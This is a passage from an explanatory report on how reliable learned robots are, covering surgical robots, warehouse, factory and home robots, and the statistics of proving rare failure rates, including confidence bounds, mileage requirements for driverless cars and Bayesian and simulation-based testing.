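Recalls provide broader but less specific evidence. Reuters cites an August 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* in which researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, roughly twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules.

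Early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed problems that ordinary use revealed. They do not show that learned components caused those problems, since a company may recall an AI device because of a battery, a label or conventional code. The 60 devices are AI medical devices in general, not just surgical tools. Other AI devices named in reports to the FDA include a heart monitor that allegedly missed abnormal heartbeats and an ultrasound system that allegedly misidentified parts of a fetus.

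### SRT-H on eight gallbladders

A surgeon using TruDi can stop if the screen seems wrong. SRT-H, which Kim and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, instead moves the instruments itself. It performs the clipping and cutting phase of a gallbladder removal on a research version of the da Vinci robot.

The phase has 17 steps. The robot grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on one tube and cuts it, then clips and cuts a second tube in the same way. The tubes are usually the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. The instrument returns to its starting position after every clip or cut, and each return counts as a step.

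*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consist of more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, or about 20 hours of recordings. Two research assistants without clinical roles, trained by a surgical resident, operated the robot. To repeat the steps many times on one organ, they used non-locking clips and stopped the scissors before the blades closed. They made a real cut only in the last repetition, so the data contain at most 68 real cuts, two per organ.

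In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as beside the gallbladder after a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. These recovery demonstrations are a safeguard against compounding error.

SRT-H has a high-level planner and a low-level policy. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, deeplearning.ai's account of the system, the planner processes the five latest endoscope images every three seconds. It outputs the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube; a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself; and a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The low-level policy receives the correction if the flag is set and the next step if not. It combines that instruction with camera images to generate about two seconds of motion.

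The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had seen in training. It corrected itself an average of six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. Examples on the Kim and colleagues project page show the clip applier aiming at both tubes at once, or overshooting its target, and the planner redirecting it.

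The planner also made mistakes, choosing the right next step 97% of the time, the right flag 95% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. If those accuracies held during a five-minute run, it would give about three wrong next steps and five wrong flags per 100 decisions. The operations still succeeded, presumably because a wrong instruction can do little damage before the planner issues another one, although that protection is weaker once the scissors start to close.

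The robot made its decisions and movements without human intervention, but people dissected the tissue beforehand to expose the two tubes, loaded new clips and changed the instruments. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. Eight successes are also too few to show that failures are rare, since a robot that failed one operation in ten would complete eight in a row 43% of the time.

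*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) later tested a single-camera version of SRT-H on the real robot and in a learned simulator. In some of the failures it describes, the scissors missed the duct or cut the wrong tube, though these failures may have happened only in simulation.

### Trials on living animals

Robots had operated autonomously on living animals before SRT-H, but with more preparation. In 2022 a robot called STAR operated on a live pig using specially marked tissue and a predetermined surgical plan, according to Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*. Periop Leader (2025) reports that STAR's latest version placed an average of nearly six stitches before a human had to correct it.

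The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) announced a live-animal trial of a learned system in December 2025. The university's own account, *The surgeon's third hand* (2025), says the robot pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels with consistent accuracy. Yee and colleagues add that the policies were trained by reinforcement learning in simulation and that the trial did not involve electrosurgery, in which an electric current cuts or seals tissue.

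Yee and colleagues used a robot to remove the appendix from live rabbits with electrosurgery. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four rabbits. A policy trained on these recordings then controlled two robot arms on four other rabbits and completed the operation in three.

The three successes depended on the surgeon. The policy receives only the last 0.2 seconds of input, so it cannot determine how far the operation has progressed. A second network was supposed to recognise the phase from the video, but it failed with the endoscope used in the trial. The surgeon therefore had to select each phase with a key, in effect deciding when the robot should stop lifting the appendix and start cutting. Activating the current also required an operator's permission, a closed instrument and two consecutive requests from the policy.

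Before the live trial, the team compared 31 designs in simulation. The designs with smaller errors on recorded actions tended to behave less safely when they controlled the robot. When the team corrected each sensor's delay separately, the average error in instrument depth fell from 2.7 to 1.4 mm, and the robot lifted the appendix in 81% of simulated runs, compared with 19% without the correction.

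They also found that training first on dead rabbits did not change any decisions in the live ones. This suggests that practice on organs outside the body may contribute little to performance inside it. Although this is only one result on one operation, it is a reason to be cautious about expecting SRT-H to repeat its perfect score in living patients.

### Helping the surgeon

Other learned robots do part of a surgical assistant's job. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on 120 demonstrations to grasp a piece of bowel that the surgeon points to and hold it taut. It uses only the endoscope's images because wrist cameras like SRT-H's are often impractical in keyhole surgery.

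Mazza and colleagues' policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on an artificial abdomen. It succeeded in 13 of 20 when tested with new grasping points, dim light, partly hidden tissue or a moved camera. It succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on pig bowel outside the body, and in two of the three failures the robot grasped two loops of bowel at once and pulled both. Mazza and colleagues also tried the policy in live pigs, where they attribute failed grasps to the lack of depth information, but they give no success rate for those tests.

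Two general vision-language-action models, SmolVLA and π0.5, failed all 20 attempts on the artificial abdomen after training on the same demonstrations. SmolVLA moved erratically and dangerously against the bowel, and π0.5 often started pulling before it had a secure grip. Mazza and colleagues attribute the failures to too little training data for models of this size.

*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates several policies on a surgical assistant's task, following the suture while a surgeon stitches, and concludes that this is a feasible target for imitation learning. The success rate of such a robot depends on whether it is measured per stitch or per wound. If the robot failed on ten of 100 stitches, each in a different five-stitch wound, it would succeed on 90% of the stitches but on only half of the wounds.

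A success rate can also leave out burdens on the patient. *Toward Autonomous Soft Robotic Endovascular Navigation via Imitation Learning* (2025) tested policies that steer a device through blood vessels to an aneurysm, a bulge in the vessel wall. The best policy reached its target in 15 of 20 attempts. It used an injection, presumably of the dye that makes vessels visible on X-rays, every 14.3 seconds on average, compared with 22.4 and 27.8 seconds for clinicians. A patient would therefore receive more dye in a procedure of the same length.

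### What the trials leave out

A January 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, found no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. Any conclusions about patients therefore have to rely on the animal and laboratory trials, which omit several of the conditions that make surgery dangerous.

**Bleeding.** SRT-H still worked when Kim and colleagues put red dye on the tissue. This tests whether the policy recognises tissue that looks bloody, but not whether the robot can find and close a bleeding vessel while blood covers the view, because an organ outside the body has no circulation. The live rabbits had circulation, but three completed operations are too few to learn much about how a robot handles a severe bleed that might occur once in several hundred operations.

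A third robot arm and a custom rack held the gallbladder still while SRT-H's training data was collected. In a living patient, the organs move with each breath. SRT-H executes its movements in chunks, so breathing can shift a tube after the robot has taken the image and before the clip closes.

**Unusual anatomy.** Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the pig organs because, for example, the artery crossed the duct or branched. People judged this by looking at each organ. In a hospital, someone would have to do the same for every patient, or the robot would have to recognise when not to proceed. SRT-H was trained only on organs with two separable tubes, so it had no examples of how to handle a third.

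Some surgical injuries become apparent only after the procedure. Mazza and colleagues had three reviewers judge each attempt from its final image, which had to show the bowel held by both instruments and pulled tight enough. That image can't show a bruise that develops overnight or a small tear that leaks two days later, and an organ outside the body will never show either. One of the stroke patients in the TruDi lawsuits had left the hospital before it became apparent that something had gone wrong.

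## Failure rates in warehouses, factories, deliveries and homes

Surgical robots that act on a learned policy have made too few attempts for a reliable estimate of their failure rate. Warehouse robots make hundreds of attempts an hour, so chance affects their measured failure rates much less, and the harder problem is deciding what to count.

A *task failure* is an attempt in which the robot doesn't do its job, such as dropping a parcel. An *intervention* occurs when a person has to help, in person or remotely. An *injury* is physical harm to a person. A robot can do well on one measure and badly on another. An arm that misses one pick in seven may never hurt anyone if people can't get near it. A home robot that a remote operator steers through every chore may have few task failures and constant interventions. A robot can also injure someone while completing its task, which is why *Towards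 Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* criticizes completion rates that mix safe and unsafe successes.

### A stowing robot at Amazon

Some of the most detailed published failure rates come from Amazon. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks et al., 2025) describes a robot that packs items into fabric shelves in a working warehouse. Learned models estimate the free space in each compartment, and engineered routines push the contents aside and insert the item.

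People checked the outcomes of the latest 100,000 attempts. The robot stowed the item correctly in 85.9% of them. In 9.3% it failed but kept hold of the item and returned it for another try. In 3.8% an item fell to the floor, and in 0.24% the robot damaged something. The remaining 0.8% includes items left sticking out of a compartment.

In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At a success rate of 85.9%, that means about 261 attempts an hour, which gives these approximate failure rates:

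| What counts as a failure | Success rate | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Item not stowed correctly | 85.9% | 37 |
| Item dropped or damaged | 96.0% | 10 |
| Item damaged | 99.8% | 0.6 |

All three rows describe the same robot. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) put reliability in warehouse deployments at over 99%, possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists. One of their examples is Vulcan, an Amazon arm that picks and stows items. The roboticists may have counted only costly failures, or the robots may have improved since early 2025, but nobody can tell without the number of attempts and a definition of failure.

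Hudson and colleagues stress that if the robot keeps hold of the item, a failed attempt only wastes time, whereas a person has to deal with dropped or damaged goods. The robot drops many items because it doesn't detect that an insertion is going wrong. Thin or soft items transmit little force to its sensors, so it may let go of a toy that has caught on the edge of the compartment.

Amazon's choice of stowing method also affects the failure rate. Placing an item in free space succeeded in 90.7% of attempts, and pushing other items aside first succeeded in 66.7%. Avoiding the second method would raise the success rate, but it would leave usable space empty and require more shelf changes, which take about six seconds each. In a separate test, software that used learned predictions of success to decide which risks to take raised the stowing rate from 308 to 326 items an hour.

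The figures also exclude items that never reach the robot. A worker first removes damaged goods and unsuitable items such as liquids, and Amazon designed the system to handle 80% of the warehouse's stock.

### Three failures an hour

Suppose a robot makes 600 picks an hour and 99.5% succeed. It fails 600 × 0.005 = 3 times an hour, or 60 times in a 20-hour day. The cost depends on what happens next:

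- If the robot notices each miss and picks again in six seconds, it loses 18 seconds an hour, or 0.5% of its time.
- If a person needs two minutes to fetch each parcel, the robot takes up six minutes of work an hour. One worker could look after ten such robots at most, with no time for anything else.
- If nobody notices, 60 parcels a day go missing or to the wrong place.

A success rate of 99.5% is therefore acceptable only if each failure does little harm and is noticed. If even one failure in 1,000 injured someone, three failures an hour would cause an injury about every two weeks.

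*Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods for Amazon's parcel-picking robots, using a million picks for each, in test cells that resemble the company's warehouses. A learned model that adjusts where the suction cups touch the parcel cut missed picks from 2.23% to 1.80%. The published confidence intervals are narrower than the roughly ±0.03 percentage points that a million independent picks would justify, but the improvement is still far too large to be chance.

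At 600 picks an hour, the better method would miss about 11. The missed-pick rate includes both parcels that stay on the conveyor for another try and parcels that fall outside it, where a person has to clear them. The share of picks that lifted more than one parcel rose slightly, from 0.84% to 0.89%. If the robot doesn't detect the extra parcel, it may send it to the wrong destination, so the fall in missed picks alone may overstate the benefit.

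The failure rate also depends on what is counted, as with stitches and wounds in surgery. The supermarket-stocking robot in *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) succeeded in over 98% of 724 operations on single objects. Those operations made up 70 stocking tasks, of which the robot completed 61 without a fault. Only one of the nine failures needed a person to intervene. The failure rate was therefore under 2% per operation and 13% per task, and the intervention rate was 1.4% per task.

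### When a person has to help

Intervention rates depend on the rule for when people step in. *Habilis-β* (2026) proposes a test in which a robot repeats one task for a fixed time, typically an hour. Testers record an intervention when the robot exceeds a time limit, or when an operator stops a physical robot that then needs help to recover.

*TCAM for Autonomous Deformable Manipulation* (2026) describes a competition-winning robot that would look worse under this rule. The robot generated all its own movements, but the team watched it and stopped and reset it when recovery seemed unlikely. To work unattended, a warehouse robot would need to detect such failures itself.

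An acceptable intervention rate also depends on how fast the robot works. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) suggests an illustrative target for a commercial kitchen of more than 95% task success and at most about one human takeover per hour at busy times. At 20 tasks an hour, a robot with a 95% success rate fails once an hour, so a person could handle every failure. At 100 tasks an hour, it fails five times and would have to resolve four of those failures itself to stay within the target.

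### Humanoids in factories

Companies that test humanoid robots tend to publish how much work the robots did, but not how often they failed. Figure, a US robot maker, reports in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts. Assembly Magazine (2025) puts the number of robots at two. BMW Group also says the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 vehicles, which indicates how much it was used but not how reliably it worked.

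Figure's targets were to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no interventions in a shift. The company doesn't say whether the robots met either target. The 90,000 parts took about 30,000 cycles, so a 99% success rate would allow about 300 failed cycles, or more than two per ten-hour shift. The robots would have had to correct all of these themselves to meet the second target.

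*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists other company claims, including that Agility Robotics' Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 containers for the logistics firm GXO. According to the paper, reports from manufacturing do not disclose intervention counts.

Figure has also shown its humanoids sorting parcels. Rivière and Denain describe a one-hour uncut demonstration with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026) relays a claim that a team of the robots sorted 101,391 packages in 81 hours without human intervention, or about 1,250 an hour for the whole team. This report is second-hand and unverified, and the total does not show how many packages the robots handled correctly. A team can also keep a run going while one of its robots is out of service.

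A broader assessment suggests that few general-purpose models are ready for factory work. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 models against 149 industrial criteria, such as safety and response time. Even the best models met only a fraction of them. The researchers made these judgements with help from a language model and checked them against experts' views. The study assessed readiness for industrial use and did not measure failure rates.

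### Pavements, drones and homes

*CostNav* (2025) quotes an estimate by the operator Serve Robotics that its pavement delivery robots can navigate over 80% of their environment autonomously. Remote staff help with the rest, such as some road crossings and blocked paths. This figure cannot be converted into interventions per delivery, because a robot could cover 95% of the distance by itself and still need help at one crossing on every trip.

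The record for delivery drones is similarly incomplete. It includes crashes of Amazon's drones in Oregon and Arizona, but not the number of flights needed to calculate a crash rate.

Some indoor service robots have better records. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites field tests of a wheeled robot that opened doors and rode elevators to carry items and messages in a care home and a university office building. It failed in nine of 79 runs at one site (88.6% success) and eight of 40 at the other (80.0% success). These are too few failures to establish that the success rate differs between the sites.

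*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* cites an 81% success rate over 109 tasks in homes for Dobb-E, a research system with a simple gripper. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, the company Figure reports 56% success on whole tasks in its own evaluation, which covered 30 homes new to its robot. Figure's tasks may have been longer, and the company counted any attempt that required a safety intervention as a failure, so the lower rate does not show that its robot is worse.

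Buyers of a home robot may find that most chores get done even though its learned policy can do few of them unaided, because a remote operator helps with the rest. 1X sells its NEO humanoid with remote supervision by an expert for chores it can't yet do alone. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an MIT Technology Review assessment that NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks.

Videos are even weaker evidence of reliability. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a robot that performs 61 consecutive actions in four minutes, with no data available on error rates or the number of attempts. If each action succeeded 95% of the time, independently, about one attempt in 23 would produce a flawless video, and at 99% more than half would.

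### Injuries

None of these success rates measures injuries. Hudson and colleagues' categories cover dropped and damaged goods, but not harm to workers.

Official injury statistics for industrial robots can't fill this gap. Rivière and Denain note that the large majority of industrial robots follow scripted or teleoperated routines, and many of them work behind fences. The injury rate of these robots is a useful baseline for the risk that factories already accept, but it can't show how safe a learned policy would be among people.

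A learned robot could be more dangerous if it fails more often, even behind the same fence. A robot that drops ten items an hour drops 200 in a 20-hour day. If a worker had to enter its workspace to collect each one, these seemingly harmless failures would expose someone to the arm 200 times a day. Collecting the items together during a planned stop would reduce that risk without changing the robot's success rate.

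Pilot projects are too small to measure injury rates. Workplace injury rates are often expressed per 200,000 hours, the yearly total for 100 full-time workers. If a robot caused three injuries per 200,000 hours, it would cause an average of about 0.02 injuries in the 1,250 hours that Figure's robots ran at BMW, so a pilot without an injury would be weak evidence of safety.

A robot can also prevent injuries. Amazon's stowing robot prioritizes high shelves, which people need step ladders to reach. A full comparison would include both the falls and strains that workers avoid and any injuries the robot causes.

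### What a usable record would contain

No public body appears to collect data on both these robots' failures and how much the robots are used. Even for cars, NHTSA collects crash reports but not mileage, and most warehouse and factory robots never use a public road. Safety regulators have little reason to ask for reports of parcels dropped on private premises, because these are commercial losses. They do have reason to ask for reports of worker injuries, but those reports need not include how many picks the robot made beforehand.

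Companies also have a commercial reason to keep intervention rates private, because these rates show how much human labour an "autonomous" robot still needs. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* found no peer-reviewed study of the economics of dexterous robots, only material from vendors and analysts. Failure rates also lack a common unit, since a pick, a delivery and an hour of housework are hard to compare.

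*Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026) is a research dataset that could serve as a model for better records. It logs a mobile robot's jobs, dispatch events and states for each shift, in a laboratory where staff could cross its path. Identifiers in the tables let users check the records against each other. The researchers also compared the number of records between shifts, which can keep missing records from being mistaken for a quiet shift. They found one shift with far fewer records than the rest.

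For robots in commercial use, a record would need at least:

- **Exposure:** attempts, operating hours and hours with people within reach, plus the share of items or jobs that people kept from the robot.
- **Outcomes:** success, recovery without help, task failure, damage, near miss and injury, with fixed definitions.
- **Interventions:** who helped, whether remotely or on site, for how long, and whether the robot or a person noticed the problem.
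- **Conditions:** the software version, site, task and types of object.

Operators would also have to share these records in a common format, because injuries may be too rare for a single operator to measure their rate.

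## What testing can prove about rare failures

Even a complete record of a robot's attempts gives limited evidence about failures that have not happened yet. SRT-H, the learned system that clips and cuts during gallbladder removal, succeeded on all eight of its test organs, but its true failure rate is almost certainly not zero. Statistics can put an upper limit on that rate, but the limit falls slowly as successes accumulate. Testing can therefore show that a robot rarely drops parcels much more easily than it can show that a car rarely kills people.

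### A run without failures

Suppose every trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If SRT-H failed in half of all operations, it would have had only a 0.4% chance of eight successes, so its record practically rules out that rate. The usual convention is to rule out every failure rate that would have made the record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains:

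p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Successes in a row | Highest remaining failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |

SRT-H's record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. SRT-H would need 299 successes in a row to show that at least 99% of its operations succeed.

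Statisticians call this a 95% confidence bound. If the true rate were above 31%, a record this good would occur less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 31%. The bound also applies only to operations like the eight in the test, on prepared pig organs outside the body.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

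Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. At their average pace since the end of 2024, they would reach 275 million in less than two weeks. Whether that distance is enough depends on how many people have died. Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries together, and its figures imply three crashes that caused one or the other.

If one death occurs during the test, the relevant probability is that of zero or one death at the human rate. This equals e^(−m) × (1 + m), where m is the number of deaths expected at that rate, and it falls to 5% when m is 4.74. The required distance therefore rises from 275 million miles to 435 million. With three deaths, it would be 711 million.

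A single death can easily happen to a fleet that is safer than human drivers. Cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without one. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distance needed when failures do occur:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
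| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if the cars are 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million |

Driving the distance in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the cars were only 5% safer, detecting a difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. The distances for injuries are much shorter because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence about injuries but still weak evidence about deaths.

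### Why tests before release fall short

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot establish the failure rates that the most dangerous machines require: Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Both concern conventional software, but the argument applies equally to learned components:

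1. Some uses tolerate only extremely rare failures.
2. Without other evidence, showing that a failure occurs less than once in N trials takes about 3N trials without one.
3. Nobody can run that many realistic trials before release.
4. Trials count only if their conditions match those of later use.
5. They count only if the software stays the same.

The acceptable failure rate depends on the use. A common requirement for passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Human driving, at 25 mph, results in one death per 3.7 million hours, about 270 times that limit. Littlewood and Strigini note that the requirement for robotic surgery may be modest, because human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

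The 3/n bound gives the required number of trials, and Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. If an observer knows nothing else about a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure, its probability of running another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of doubling its record. By the same formula, a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death has a 95% chance of avoiding one for only the next 14 million miles.

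Whether testers can run enough trials depends partly on how many copies of the system they have. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would take 1.14 million years on average to fail once, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, but they drove most of them after the company opened the service to the public. The difficulty of running enough trials therefore still limits what a company can know before it exposes people to the risk.

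Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to readers who took their argument to set one numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do.

It is hard to test a robot under the same conditions it will meet in use. A bound on failure rate from dry streets in Phoenix does not cover snow. Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. If a warehouse robot picks the same kind of parcel 1,000 times, those picks are closer to one trial than to 1,000 as evidence of how it handles unfamiliar parcels.

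### Finding and fixing faults

One objection to requiring that the software stay the same is that engineers fix the failures they find, so the repaired software should fail less often than its record shows.

Repairing the faults found in testing usually makes a system more reliable, but the improvement slows down. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a command and control system. The estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and repairs, and 1,054 units after 130. That is less than a fourfold improvement, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Improvement slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later repairs remove faults that cause failures less often.

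*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows how little testing can improve a car's safety when there are many rare kinds of dangerous surprise. Suppose the car meets a surprise once every million miles, and engineers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the car meets each kind about ten times, and the engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the car meets only about 1% of them. Fixing all of those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

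Both cars have the same failure rate before the repairs, so the rate alone does not show how much the repairs will help. The engineers can get some idea by checking whether the same kinds of failure recur. If nearly every failure in the test is of a new kind, many more kinds probably remain.

### How updates weaken old evidence

A repair can also make the software worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the risk a bad fix can add, and that only long operation without a failure can rebuild confidence. This is a particular problem for learned components, because retraining a network on one kind of object can change its output for others.

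The strictest response is to discard all evidence from before an update. Waymo's cars averaged about 12 million miles a month between the end of 2024 and June 2026. If the company updated the software monthly and counted only the newest version, a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below 25 per 100 million miles, which is 23 times the human rate. The opposite extreme is to count every mile equally, which assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous.

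In *Bayesian inference*, an assessor starts with a *prior*, which states how probable each failure rate is before the test, and then uses the test results to update those probabilities. Nobody can justify a complete prior for a new kind of machine, yet the conclusion depends heavily on the prior when failures are rare.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require only a few statements that an assessor might be able to defend. The main one is a probability θ that the car already meets an engineering goal, a failure rate of at most ε. Many priors fit such statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below a less demanding bound b is at least

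θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

In this worst case, a car that meets the goal barely meets it, and a car that misses the goal has a rate just above b, where it is hardest to tell from an acceptable car.

If b is the human fatality rate and ε is a hundredth of it, an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million, which is more than the classical figure of 275 million. An assessor who started out 95% sure would need no driving at all, so any reduction in miles is only as credible as the reasons for the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that those reasons could come from simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately from the neural networks.

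One death during testing can cancel the reduction in required miles. Under Zhao and colleagues' general formula, it raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. They assume that no car's death rate can be below one in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and other hardware can always fail. After a death, the worst case is that a car meeting the goal would be almost perfect. Even one death would be extremely unlikely for such a car, so it counts heavily against the belief that the car met the goal.

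For updates, the assessor adds a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If φ is 1, the new version needs no further miles. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million, and if φ is 0.8, about 170 million. This last figure is more than the 69 million the old version needed because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the new version meets the engineering goal. More driving by the old version can even increase the requirement, since a nearly perfect record makes it more likely that the old version was better.

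*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the same "no worse than" idea to changes in conditions, such as the move from autumn and winter to spring and summer. In practice, a company gains a great deal if it can show that an update is harmless. Rerunning recorded drives through both the old and new versions can support that belief, although 99% confidence is hard to justify this way.

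These methods also depend on detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. They find that if the log counts failures without recording which kind occurred, even deliberately cautious calculations can give dangerously optimistic results.

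### Testing the dangerous moments

Most miles are uneventful, so engineers try to learn more from each hour of testing by concentrating on dangerous moments. *Importance sampling* makes those moments more frequent in a simulator, then weights the results to correct for the added frequency.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 1,000 encounters, and the driverless car crashes in one of every 100 such cut-ins and never otherwise. It then crashes once in 100,000 encounters. With realistic simulated traffic, engineers would need a million encounters to see about ten crashes. If they make half of the encounters dangerous cut-ins, they need only 2,000. To correct for the extra cut-ins, they weight each crash by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.002/2,000, which is also one in 100,000.

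The correction depends on an estimate of how often cut-ins really happen. If engineers assume one in 1,000 and the true figure is three in 1,000, the estimated crash rate will be a third of what it should be. Salako and Muhammad note that engineers have used importance sampling to test complete driving systems, but that such methods typically need detailed data or a validated simulation model.

Learned adversarial traffic makes dangerous situations even more frequent in simulation. Engineers train the simulated drivers, for example by reinforcement learning, to cause collisions with the car under test. This is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't measure how often the car would fail on real roads. Without knowing how often real drivers behave like the simulated ones, an engineer cannot tell whether the car fails only in a once-in-a-century manoeuvre or also when someone merges.

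Passing 10,000 scenarios supports the claim that a car's failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 only if engineers drew the scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur, but they usually choose scenarios that seem important. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) says it remains unclear when such testing should stop and how much risk is left afterwards. Its models of the failure probability per scenario show that neither scenario-based nor mileage-based testing is always more efficient.

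More test scenarios do not necessarily help. According to *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), scenarios written by language models can contain physically impossible situations. A common measure of test coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate, is only weakly related to how many defects the tests find. Zheng and colleagues favour measuring coverage by objects, their positions and interactions, and conditions such as weather.

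### When simulated results count

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. The test that Butler and Finelli estimated would take 1.14 million years would take about four days on 100,000 simulators, each running at 1,000 times real speed. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. If those miles counted like real ones and included no deaths, they would imply a death rate at least 36 times lower than that of human drivers.

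Simulated miles don't count the same as real miles, because the simulator can be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that when simulations are easy to run, the doubt shifts to the test software and the *oracle*, the program that decides whether each result was correct. A simulated result can support a claim about real failure rates only if situations occur in the simulation about as often as in reality, the simulated robot fails where the real one would, and the oracle recognises the failures.

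A simulator can rank policies correctly and still overstate how often they succeed, as Hickok's did. Engineers can correct such an error by running some trials both ways from the same starting positions. The estimate of real success is then

S + (r − s)

where S is the success rate over a very large number of simulated trials, and r and s are the real and simulated success rates in the matched trials.

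Suppose 80 of 100 real trials succeed and 85 of the matched simulated ones do. If the simulator disagreed with the real outcome in five pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 4.0 from the real trials alone. Getting the same precision without the simulator would take about 340 real trials. If the simulator disagreed in 25 pairs, 15 in one direction and ten in the other, the success rates are the same but the standard error rises to 5.0 points, so the engineers would get a more precise estimate from the real trials alone.

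The correction is much less useful for rare failures. If n matched trials contain no case in which the real robot failed and the simulated one succeeded, such cases could still make up as much as 3/n of all trials. After 1,000 such matched trials, the simulator could still be missing failures in three of every 1,000 trials. A claim of one failure in a million would therefore require other evidence that the simulator can be trusted, such as direct measurements of its sensor and contact models. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* describes its own formal example of matching simulated and real outcomes as only a first step.

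### Comparing two robot policies

Robotics laboratories usually want to know which of two policies works better. Answering this takes fewer trials than finding out whether a failure occurs once in a million trials, but still more than many experiments use.

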